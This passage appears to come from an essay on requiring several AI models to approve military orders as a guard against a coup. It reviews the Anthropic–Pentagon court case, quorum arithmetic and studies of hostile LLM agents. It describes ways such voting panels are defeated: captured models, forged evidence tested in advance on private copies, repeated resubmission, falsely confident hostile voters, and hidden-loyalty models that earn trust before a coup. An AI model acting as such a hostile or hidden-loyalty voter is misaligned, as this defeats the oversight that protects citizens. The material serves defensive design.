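Anthropic answered that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. It sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

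On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then, the government had largely dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin found no evidence to single out Anthropic as a likely saboteur.

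Four weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached the opposite result on the designation under the other statute. It ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority saw weighing a new technology's risks as part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

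Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties support the request and warn that the decision will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

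According to a Korean account of BBC reporting, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, somewhat later than planned because so many systems contained it (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

A military can end up with more suppliers after removing one. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". The Pentagon's classified systems now use models from several companies, which is a better starting point for a gate than Claude alone. For GenAI.mil, however, the dispute reduced the planned number of developers from four to three.

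The case is a poor precedent for giving a model a secure place on a gate. Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto, and a gate deliberately gives a veto to any three of seven models. Even Lin's ruling wouldn't protect a model's vote, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Suppliers might also decline to take part, since a company that forbids the use of its models in lethal autonomous warfare might not want them to authorize it.

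A government needs some way to drop a supplier it doesn't trust, and none of this suggests that the officials involved were planning a coup. But a faction planning one from the same offices would have the same powers. It might not need to expel any suppliers, since those that had seen a competitor lose its government business might adjust their models to avoid the same treatment.

### Making the list harder to change

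A military can make expulsion less useful to the faction by suspending suspect models without lowering the threshold. Suppose the faction holds three of seven models and gets three honest ones suspended. The gate still requires five approvals, but only four models can vote, so nothing passes. The faction can block orders, but it could already do that with three models. To force an order through, it would also have to get the threshold lowered or fill the empty places with models it has captured.

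Those changes could be made to take effect only after a delay. In the Anthropic case, Lin paused the measures challenged in the California court within about a month, and on April 8 the appeals court refused to pause the designation challenged there. A 60-day delay would have given both courts time for a first decision, but not for their final rulings, which took about six and seven months. A faction planning to seize power in one night could hardly wait 60 days for a change, but it could have the list changed months beforehand, when nobody suspects a coup. The appeals court also gave weight to the country's active military conflict, and plotters would probably claim an emergency of their own.

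If the models themselves must approve changes under a five-of-seven rule, a faction with three models couldn't expel the honest ones, but it could stop anybody from expelling its own. It seems safer to combine an immediate power to suspend models with a slow, separate procedure for replacing them than to give either power to the models or the ministry alone. The replacement procedure must be controlled by people whom the ministry can't dismiss, or the faction can use it too.

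A system can also have no single list. García-Pérez and Gotsman study the payment network Stellar, where each participant chooses which others it trusts. A set of participants forms a quorum if it contains, for each of its members, a group that this member has chosen to trust. Some participants may lie about their choices and give different accounts to different participants, who may then disagree about what counts as a quorum. García-Pérez and Gotsman prove that even then, one of Stellar's basic procedures can stop honest participants from accepting conflicting messages, provided that any two quorums share an honest member.

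A military could borrow this idea by letting each base keep its own list of trusted models. A faction in the ministry could then no longer change every list with one order. But the lists would have to overlap heavily to prevent bases from acting on conflicting orders. Suppose one base trusts models A, B, C and D, another trusts D, E, F and G, and each requires three approvals. A, B and C could approve an order to defend the parliament while E, F and G approve an order to withdraw from it, even though every model voted honestly and only once.

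## What if models that nobody captured approve a wrongful order?

The thresholds so far assume that every honest model will reject a wrongful order. Suppose a faction has captured two models on a five-of-seven gate. It submits an order to seal off the parliament, supported by a forged intelligence report of a bomb in the chamber. If the report leads three of the five honest models to approve the order, it passes, even though the gate was designed to withstand two captured models.

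Classical theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every participant outside the faulty set computes the right result. An AI model can follow every rule of the vote, answer on time and sign only once, and still be wrong about whether an order is lawful. He and Yu call such an error an *epistemic fault*. They use the term *Honest Quorum Problem* for cases where enough rule-abiding voters make such an error together to approve something invalid.

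### Room for honest mistakes

He and Yu add two numbers to f. The first, e, is the largest number of mistaken approvals that a wrongful order should receive. The second, u, is the largest number of honest votes that may turn out to be unusable when an order is rightful. A vote is unusable if the model wrongly refuses, abstains or misses the deadline, or if the gate can't match the vote with the others. In one of He and Yu's examples, two models write the same access rule with its parts in a different order, and software that compares the text literally treats them as different proposals.

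The conditions on k become:

- **To stop wrongful orders:** k > f + e, because the captured models and the mistaken ones together must fall short of a quorum.
- **To prevent a split:** 2k − n > f, as before. A mistaken model still signs only one order per decision, so its mistakes don't make a split easier.
- **To let rightful orders through:** k ≤ n − f − u, because the captured models may refuse while up to u honest votes are unusable.

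No k satisfies all three conditions unless the gate has enough models. The first and third conditions together require n ≥ 2f + e + u + 1, and the second and third require n ≥ 3f + 2u + 1.

In an example from He and Yu, one of seven models may be captured and two may approve by mistake. The table also includes a case in which a second honest vote may be unusable.

| Condition (n = 7, f = 1, e = 2) | If u = 1 | If u = 2 |
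|---|---|---|
| Stop wrongful orders | k at least 4 | k at least 4 |
| Prevent a split | k at least 5 | k at least 5 |
| Let rightful orders through | k at most 5 | k at most 4 |
| Thresholds that work | 5 | none |

With one more hesitant model, no threshold works. Adding an eighth model and still requiring five approvals would fix this. So would using a single trusted counter, which removes the need for the second condition and lets the gate require four approvals out of seven.

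When each drone counts votes, guarding against honest models that hesitate takes more models than guarding against honest models that approve a wrongful order, up to a point. Each unusable honest vote (u) adds two models to the minimum of 3f + 2u + 1, where f is the number of captured models. Mistaken approvals (e) add none until e exceeds f + u, because a quorum large enough to prevent a split already leaves room for them. The five-of-seven gate that withstands two captured models can therefore also withstand two mistaken approvals, but it can't tolerate even one unusable honest vote, because a rightful order needs approval from all five honest models.

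A more cautious designer could count every mistaken model as captured. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, a 2026 paper on groups of language models, defines faults this way because the other participants can't tell an honest error from an attack. With f = 1 and e = 2, the usual formula requires ten models instead of seven. He and Yu regard this approach as safe but wasteful, because it guards against mistaken models signing two conflicting orders, which mistaken models don't do.

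### Models that answer at random

Some researchers question whether Byzantine guarantees carry over to language models. These models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can approve an order and refuse it a minute later. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) says it is unclear how guarantees for deterministic algorithms translate to such models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which discusses AI agents on blockchains, says the number of correct voters becomes a random variable, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

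The objection holds for systems like PBFT, whose machines must carry out the same requests and reach the same results. But a gate's models only vote on a fixed order, and the counting arguments don't depend on how a model decides its vote. Even if all five honest models on a five-of-seven gate voted by coin toss, two captured models couldn't split the forces, as long as each honest model signed at most one order.

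Protection against a split is therefore as certain for random voters as for predictable ones. The other two guarantees hold whenever the mistaken approvals stay within e and the unusable votes within u. He and Yu point out that if each limit fails at most 5% of the time, both hold at least 90% of the time. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) similarly assumes that honest agents' bad answers stay within a known probability distribution. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that classical filters could bring about agreement among language-model agents that had failed to reach it on their own, though the answer they agree on may still be wrong.

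So randomness alone doesn't defeat the theory. If each honest model had an independent 5% chance of approving a particular wrongful order, a faction that had captured two models on a five-of-seven gate would get the other three approvals it needs only about 0.12% of the time. The objection is stronger against the assumption that anybody knows e.

### What the votes cannot reveal

We can't tell from the votes whether e is small. Suppose five models approve the order to seal off the parliament. There may really be a bomb, or the faction may have forged the report, and the models could sign the same approvals in both cases. A gate that receives only votes will therefore pass the wrongful order if it passes the rightful one. Raising k doesn't help, because seven models could also approve in both cases.

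He and Yu prove this for every rule based only on who voted and how. Guaranteeing correct decisions requires something more, such as a mechanical test of validity, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a justified limit on mistaken approvals. Software could check whether the officer who issued an order holds the command, or whether a court signed a warrant, but not whether an emergency is genuine, which a faction would probably lie about.

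To justify a limit, He and Yu propose giving the models many test cases with known answers and recording how many models approve each invalid one. Average error rates are not enough because they don't show how often several models fail on the same case. Suppose five honest models each approve 5% of wrongful orders. If their errors are independent, the faction has a 0.12% chance of finding three mistaken approvals among them. If there are 1% of wrongful orders that every honest model would approve, and the models otherwise err independently with the same overall error rate, that chance rises to about 1.1%. Adding more models with the same blind spot can't bring it below 1%.

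Groups of models with the same correlation between each pair's errors can still differ in how often most of their members fail together. Such failures may also be too rare to show up in testing. If none of 500 wrongful test orders drew more than e mistaken approvals, the true rate of wrongful orders that do could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

### Mistakes that coincide

Software engineers once had separate teams write the same program, an approach called *N-version programming*, in the hope that the versions would rarely share design errors. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 experiment and, as He and Yu recount, showed that separately produced versions can fail together. Buying models from different suppliers stops one supplier from capturing them all, but the models can still make the same mistake.

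*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often AI models are wrong on the same questions. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the one most often chosen by 100 human annotators. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the more than 99.9% expected of independent judges.

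Kohli summarizes the overlap as a number of *effective votes*:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together. With nine models and ρ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

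Even so, two models couldn't necessarily replace the nine. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) warns that effective votes measure how much independent information a panel holds and don't predict how accurate its majority will be. Kohli's best single model matched or beat the panel, but in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 effective votes outperformed every member.

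The 5.1% matters more for a gate than the 2.18. Suppose Kohli's pairs had been wrongful orders and every error an approval. A designer who wanted mistaken approvals to exceed e at most 5% of the time would have had to set e at nine, the whole panel, so even a unanimity rule could not have kept wrongful orders out. The comparison is harsh on the models, because the sample included many pairs that people dispute.

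Better models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes tend to be more strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a study of more than 350 models, even among models from different companies and with different architectures. The paper also found that, on one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. That figure has little relevance to a gate, because the only possible mistake on a wrongful order is to approve it.

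Hossain and colleagues found the same with newer models. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On one dataset, the three models averaged 92% accuracy, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have been. Together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time, barely more than their average. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, they averaged 71%, and their majority was right only 68% of the time.

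It doesn't follow that a gate should use weaker models because they fail differently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

The p's are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. If both rates are 10% and ρ is 0.4, both models accept a given false claim 4.6% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.3 reduces this to 3.7%, while halving both rates instead reduces it to about 2%. In experiments with 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type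 of classifier, shared acceptance rose slightly.

Choosing models by how differently they behave may work better than choosing them by family. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the structure of 38 models' responses to ordinary chat prompts and assembled panels of five whose responses differed most. Under majority voting, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable panels. When four of the five had to agree, the diverse panels answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on the ones they answered. On a gate with a high threshold, this kind of diversity could therefore block more orders, which means a larger u.

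### From test questions to orders

These experiments are good evidence that a designer can't assume independence, but the designer can't use them to set a value of e for a military gate. Their questions mostly have settled answers, while courts can disagree about whether a government's act was lawful, as they did over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Most of the questions also weren't written to deceive the models, but a faction would design its order and evidence to do so. He and Yu note that a limit based on average cases can fail when an adversary chooses the case after studying the voters.

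The benchmarks could also understate how well models would perform on a gate. A model that misjudges a third of disputed sentence pairs might still refuse nearly every order to fire on a parliament. However, a faction would presumably ask for something less blatant, such as a curfew or a security cordon.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) comes closer to the problem of deceptive files. The researchers changed a number or a name in each of a set of true statements, then asked three small models whether the altered statements were true. All three accepted the same false statement about 3 times as often as independent errors would predict when a number was wrong, and about 18 times as often when a name was wrong. When the models also received a trusted reference text, the researchers found no case in which all three accepted a false statement.

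This makes the evidence at least as important as the choice of models. If the faction supplies the only file, all seven models share one source of error. If some models can consult court records or sensor data that the ministry doesn't control, they can check the forged bomb report against them. But Zhou and Lin knew that their references were correct. When they used automatically retrieved ones instead, the panel still accepted fewer false statements, but it also accepted fewer true ones.

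Giving one vote to a different kind of check can help too. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) took panels judging computer code and replaced one vote with the result of a check, such as running the code's tests. Accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on the decisions where a single vote could change the outcome, though the effective number of votes hardly changed. On a five-of-seven gate, a vote tied to a court's own register of warrants would matter only when exactly four of the other six voters approved, which is when a faction would be one vote short.

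The most encouraging result comes from *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), which tested a panel of AI validators that reviews changes to cloud computing systems before they take effect. The validators use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto a change. A single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3% and added a few seconds to each decision. However, the test left out ambiguous cases, and a faction would have good reason to submit one.

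### Submitting the order again

If commanders may resubmit an order after a failed vote, a faction can also keep resubmitting a wrongful order until enough models approve it by mistake.

Suppose an order needs five approvals from seven models, and the faction has captured two of them. Each of the other five has a 5% chance of misjudging any order, independently on every attempt. Because the captured models approve wrongful orders, such an order passes if at least three honest models approve it by mistake. The captured models also refuse rightful orders, so those pass only if all five honest models approve.

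| Attempts allowed | Wrongful order passes, new vote each time | Wrongful order passes, gate keeps earlier approvals | Rightful order passes, new vote each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.35% | 2.3% | 99% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 11% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The worst design counts approvals from failed attempts toward later ones, because each honest model then has to approve the order by mistake only once. He and Yu's cloud system prevents the reuse of old approvals by tying every vote to a particular request, its evidence and the current state of the system. A gate should do the same, but a faction could still ask for new votes.

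Limiting the number of attempts helps with that. Under these assumptions, three attempts are enough for almost any rightful order, while a wrongful one would pass only about once in 290 cases. After the third failure, the gate could require evidence from a new source or refer the question to people outside the ministry. The limit works less well if a model's errors persist from one attempt to the next. An honest model that has misunderstood a real emergency may refuse all three times, and a rightful order is then blocked permanently.

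A faction that obtains copies of the voting models, or commercial versions that behave similarly, could also try thousands of forged reports in private and submit only the one that fools the most models. The gate would then record a single attempt. Keeping the voting versions secret would make this harder for outsiders, but the officials who test new versions for the ministry would still have access.

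## Do groups of language models reach agreement when some members are hostile?

So far, the models on the gate have voted without consulting each other. A designer might want them to discuss an order first, so that a model that recognizes a forged report can warn the others. But captured models would also join the discussion, and could mislead the honest ones or keep the group from reaching a decision. Researchers have tested groups of language models under these conditions, mostly with small models and tasks much simpler than judging an order.

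### Groups that stall

*Can AI Agents Agree?* tests agents on an easy task. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group must agree on one of those starting numbers. No agent has a reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, each agent proposes a number, explains its choice to the others and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop. If that hasn't happened after 50 rounds, the game ends without a result.

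In 600 runs without any hostile agents, the groups reached a valid agreement only 41.6% of the time. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. The choice of model mattered more than group size. Groups running Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Warning the agents that hostile agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

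The researchers then put one to four hostile agents, with instructions to disrupt the group while appearing cooperative, among eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one hostile agent sharply reduced the success rate. The groups mostly failed by running out of time and seldom stopped on an invalid result. If such a group served as a gate, the hostile agents could block a decision much more easily than force one through.

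The stopping rule explains part of this. With four hostile agents in a group of twelve, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. But with one hostile agent, six of the eight were enough, and the groups still struggled to agree.

These results are weak evidence about how the best current models would behave. Both models in the study were small and came from one family, and the larger one did far better. The hostile agents were also limited to a single strategy and couldn't send different messages to different agents.

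*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* used a similar game with 15 honest agents running an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Under the three-times rule, 15 honest participants can cope with up to seven hostile ones. Yet in one set of ten runs, the agents agreed seven times with no hostile agents and only once with two. (Ten runs give only a rough estimate, and in another set the counts were six and three.) The failures don't contradict the theory, which shows only that some procedure works, because the models were improvising their own.

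The remedy was an ordinary program that removed the highest and lowest proposed numbers before each model saw the rest. With two hostile agents, it removed two numbers from each end, and the agents agreed in nearly every run. They also agreed in every run when the program removed six from each end but only four, two or no agents were hostile, so a designer would need to know only an upper limit on the number of hostile agents.

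The hostile agents were easy to filter out because they didn't know about the filter and pushed toward the ends of the range. An agent that proposed numbers within the honest range could evade it. The filter also wouldn't work on an approve-or-refuse vote, which has no extreme values to remove. But the experiment shows that a group can become much more reliable when a fixed program takes over part of the procedure.

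### Weighting votes by confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* that groups of seven agents gave correct answers even when six were "Byzantine", which seems to overturn all this. In their method, each agent gives an answer and a confidence score, and switches to a neighbor's answer if the neighbor is more confident. The group then adopts the answer with the highest average confidence, however few agents support it. If two agents answer "1" with confidences of 0.4 and 0.6, and a third answers "2" with 0.8, the group answers "2".

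In the more successful version, a small classifier estimates each model's confidence from its internal activity. When every agent was connected to every other, the share with the right answer rose from one in seven to all seven on both a math task and a safety task.

But the six Byzantine agents were trying to answer correctly and were not hostile. They ran Llama 3, a slightly weaker model than the honest agent's Llama 3.1. Zheng and colleagues picked the ten questions for each task so that strong models would tend to get them right and weak ones wrong. On such questions, a good estimate of confidence will usually identify the strong model.

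In the other version, the models stated their confidence. On the math questions, about 70% of the agents in the fully connected group were right before they exchanged anything, so most of the supposedly malicious agents already had the correct answer. The safety task is closer to what a gate has to judge, because it involved requests that can look more dangerous than they are. On that task, stated confidence raised accuracy only from 26% to 30% in the fully connected group, and accuracy fell from 20% to 9% in a tree-shaped network.

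A faction would make its captured model claim complete confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested this attack on Zheng and colleagues' method and compared that method with one in which each agent judges the others' answers for itself. In each of six rounds, an agent discards up to three of the answers it rates below its own, reads the rest, and revises its answer.

The table shows how often the stronger honest agents were right before and after the exchange, in groups of seven agents that could all communicate with each other.

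| Questions | Honest agents | Hostile agents | Weighting by stated confidence | Each agent judges for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reasoning | 4 GPT-5, 2 GPT-4o | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Competition math (MATH) | 4 GPT-4o mini, 2 GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 4 Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 2 Qwen3-4B | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| Competition math (HMMT 2025) | 4 GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

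One lying model was enough to make the method based on stated confidence fail. If a gate used this method, a faction might need to capture only one model to force an order through, instead of the five it needs under a five-of-seven rule.

The last row uses GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in any of these experiments. Before the discussion, all four honest agents had the right answer to every problem, so a vote at that point would have been right every time, by four to three. After six rounds of discussion, the better method had a correct majority on 93.3% of the problems and the other method on 10%. Strong models can therefore lose accuracy by listening to hostile ones. The hostile agents here only repeated wrong answers from a weaker model, and a hostile GPT-5.6 Sol that argued skillfully for its wrong answers might have done more damage.

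Discussion helped some groups. Small open models working on a different set of math problems became more accurate when they judged for themselves, even with one hostile member. The stronger agents' accuracy rose from 68% to 72%, and the weaker agents' from 42% to 55%. Discussion also took much more computation. Seven agents make 91 model calls over six rounds, while a vote without discussion takes seven.

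The paper also gives a condition for which agents must be able to communicate. Each agent may ignore up to F neighbors, so the network needs enough links for information to spread despite this. For any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbors outside its group. Seven models that can all receive messages from each other meet this condition for F = 3. The condition would matter more for a swarm of drones in which each drone has only a few others within radio range.

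### Weighting votes by reputation

A gate could instead base the weights on each model's past performance, so that no model can raise its own weight by sounding sure. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* describes an earlier system, Trusted MultiLLMN, that weights votes by reputation and requires more than two-thirds of the honest weight. He and Yu built a panel to review changes to cloud systems, and its control software also calculates weights, based partly on each validator's record. Without this weighting, the panel approved 2.1% of unsafe changes instead of 0.3% and rejected more safe ones.

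That is good evidence that such weights reduce mistakes. They offer less protection against capture, because a model with a hidden loyalty can vote correctly for years and earn a large weight before the coup.

Unequal weights also make some models much more useful to capture. Suppose one model on a seven-model gate has three votes and the other six have one each, and an order needs seven of the nine votes. An attacker who captures the three-vote model can block every order, because the others have only six votes between them. With equal votes and a five-of-seven rule, the attacker would have to capture three models to do the same.

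### Agreeing on the reasons

Two models can approve an order for incompatible reasons. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, asked whether a group could certify that its members agree on the reasons as well as the verdict. Ten agents, two of them hostile, judged whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. A decision needed five signatures, and a stronger kind of decision also needed five explanations similar in meaning.

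Requiring agents' explanations to match, as well as their verdicts, made decisions no safer. Xu and Ounis proved that whenever enough explanations match to guarantee a correct verdict, the count of verdicts already guarantees it. ("Correct" here means the verdict that a majority of honest agents favored, which could still be mistaken.) In their tests, a certified majority vote and the stricter rule reached decisions in the same cases.

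Xu and Ounis also found a flaw in their own system. On one claim about the climate, five honest agents answered "insufficient" and three answered "support". The two hostile agents voted "support", and the published rule broke the five-to-five tie in favor of "support", so the honest minority's verdict received five valid signatures. Xu and Ounis fixed this by refusing to decide ties, which prevented a decision in at most 2% of cases. The overlap rule for quorums would also have avoided the error. With ten voters and two captured, an order needs seven approvals, so neither side of a five-to-five split can pass anything.

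The group also reached a decision less often when the hostile agents could read the honest votes before casting their own (64% of cases, compared with 72% when they could not). A gate should therefore keep every vote secret until all have been cast.

Explanations might still be useful to investigators after a vote, but software can't easily tell which ones are corrupt. Xu and Ounis had hostile agents vote with the honest ones while giving distorted reasons. A model that compares texts by meaning caught at most 8% of the distorted explanations when allowed to wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. A simpler check of the wording caught between 38% and 80%. Detection was difficult because honest agents' free-form explanations differed more from each other than from the distorted ones. A stricter answer format reduced the differences among honest agents twentyfold, so a gate that records reasons should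 probably use a fixed format for them.

### Does debate help at all?

Even without hostile members, debate adds little to voting. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two methods on seven sets of questions, using five copies of the same model.

| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Separate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

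They found that with a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, voting still accounted for most of the improvement over a single agent.

Their explanation treats each agent's beliefs as an urn of balls, each marked with an answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, and when it hears another agent's answer, it adds a ball with that mark. Suppose every urn holds six right balls and four wrong ones. An agent then hears the right answer with probability 60%, which gives it seven right balls out of eleven. Otherwise it has six out of eleven. The expected share of right balls is

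0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6,

exactly what it was before. Debate can move a particular group toward the right answer or away from it, but on average it moves nobody closer. Voting, in contrast, benefits from numbers. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, independently, their majority is right 68% of the time.

Real models need not behave like urns, since a good argument can be more persuasive than a bad one. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones, but a gate can do that only if it has some way to recognize a correct answer.

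In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested newer small models and separated the effect of debate from that of extra thinking time. Three copies of a model either read each other's answers or reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Debate improved accuracy by about one percentage point over a vote on the first answers. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after reconsidering alone. For a gate, the small gain in accuracy does not justify this added risk, because no threshold can stop a wrongful order that every model approves.

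The agents often switched answers before working through the question themselves. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers and made them answer at once. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of those that had just read other agents' messages already gave their new answer, compared with 22% of those reconsidering alone. The gap was smaller for the other two models. A claim that a message came from an agent with a good track record influenced the models more than a claim of professional status. A captured model could presumably make either claim falsely.

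Each of these groups consisted of copies of one model. Models from different developers may contain different knowledge, so debate could improve their answers more. This is the best remaining argument for debate on a gate, but these experiments don't show that the benefit would outweigh the danger from captured members.

### Voting separately

Alternatively, each model can judge the order alone and send a signed vote to a fixed counting program. The models don't negotiate, so they can't stall as the number-guessing groups did. At the deadline, the program checks whether enough approvals have arrived. A captured model can still withhold its vote, but it can't persuade the others to withhold theirs.

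This also keeps f meaningful, because the thresholds for forcing through, blocking and splitting assume that a faction controls only the votes of the models it has captured. If models debate, a faction with two captured models on a five-of-seven gate might persuade three honest ones to approve, and the number of captures would no longer limit the damage.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* tested a system called DecentLLMs, in which worker agents answer a question independently and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria. A program then combines the scores using the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. This limits the influence of a few extreme scores.

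One test used a single question and eight honest evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The system chose a correct answer with six hostile evaluators, but with seven it chose the hostile worker's answer, even though the honest evaluators were still the majority. The honest evaluators were probably easier to outweigh because they disagreed with each other, while the hostile ones all gave the same extreme scores.

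DecentLLMs answered 71% of 100 questions correctly, compared with 64% and 50% for two systems in which agents vote on a leader's proposal. The comparison is weak because the researchers didn't run those two systems, but assumed that each would accept an answer of a certain rank. The evaluators took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, however many agents were hostile. That might be acceptable for an order to deploy troops, but would be far too slow for missile defense.

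He and Yu's panel, which usually decides within seconds, comes closer to what a gate needs. Its validators run in isolated environments without network access and return signed votes, which a separate component checks before anything happens. Even with this isolation, when every validator used the same model, the panel approved 21.0% of unsafe changes, slightly more than a single agent that checked its own work. The experiment measured mistakes and included no captured validators, so it supports having diverse models vote separately but doesn't show how such a panel would perform under attack.

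### The cost of silence

Models that vote separately don't correct each other's errors. If one model notices that the bomb report carries the wrong signature, it can refuse the order, but the other six may never learn why, and five of them can still approve it. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that majority voting suppresses the right answer whenever only a minority has found it, and proposes a classifier that decides when to overturn the majority. On a gate, that classifier would be as obvious a target for capture as a judge model.

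Checking what one model has noticed would be safer than having the models debate it. A model that refuses an order could name a fact that software can verify, such as whether the signature matches the ministry's records. The gate would look up the answer, give it to every model without revealing which one had asked, and hold a new vote. This helps only if the faction doesn't control the records.

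A gate could also have the models vote separately and read the objections, then let them withdraw approvals but not add any. A captured model could not use this discussion to gain approvals for a wrongful order, but it could more easily block a rightful one by talking honest models out of approving it.

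## What has happened where thresholds already guard missiles, aircraft and money?

No military has publicly fielded a system in which AI models must agree before force is used, so there is no record of how such systems fail. But US missile crews already have to vote before a nuclear missile launches, and several keyholders often have to sign before a large sum of cryptocurrency moves. Spacecraft and airliners carry several computers in case one breaks. Some of these systems have failed, and investigators have often worked out how many separate things had to go wrong.

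### Two votes to launch a missile

The US Air Force controls its Minuteman III nuclear missiles by vote. A squadron has five underground launch control centers, each responsible for ten missiles, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*. The two officers in a center must turn their keys and switches at the same moment to send one launch vote. At the Delta One center, the launch switches were 12 feet apart, so nobody could turn both alone, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*. A center can send its vote to any number of the squadron's missiles, but a launch takes two different votes, as 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* illustrates with a simulated key turn.

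This appears to be a 2-of-5 rule. One rogue crew can't launch anything, and two would have enough votes but would also need the codes that enable and launch the missiles. Four of the five crews would have to refuse in order to block a launch by staying silent. A crew can also try to inhibit a launch, but *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese from a missile wing's public affairs office, says that several other centers together can override it. Even if a faction had compromised every missileer on duty, an aircraft could still send launch commands by radio, which the missiles have a mode for accepting.

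Forcing an order through a five-of-seven gate takes more captures than blocking one, but in a Minuteman squadron blocking takes more. Wiese explains that the Air Force wants both "positive control", the ability to launch whenever the president orders it, whatever the obstacles, and "nuclear surety", the prevention of any launch the president has not ordered. A low threshold serves positive control, presumably because an enemy's attack could destroy several centers before their crews could vote.

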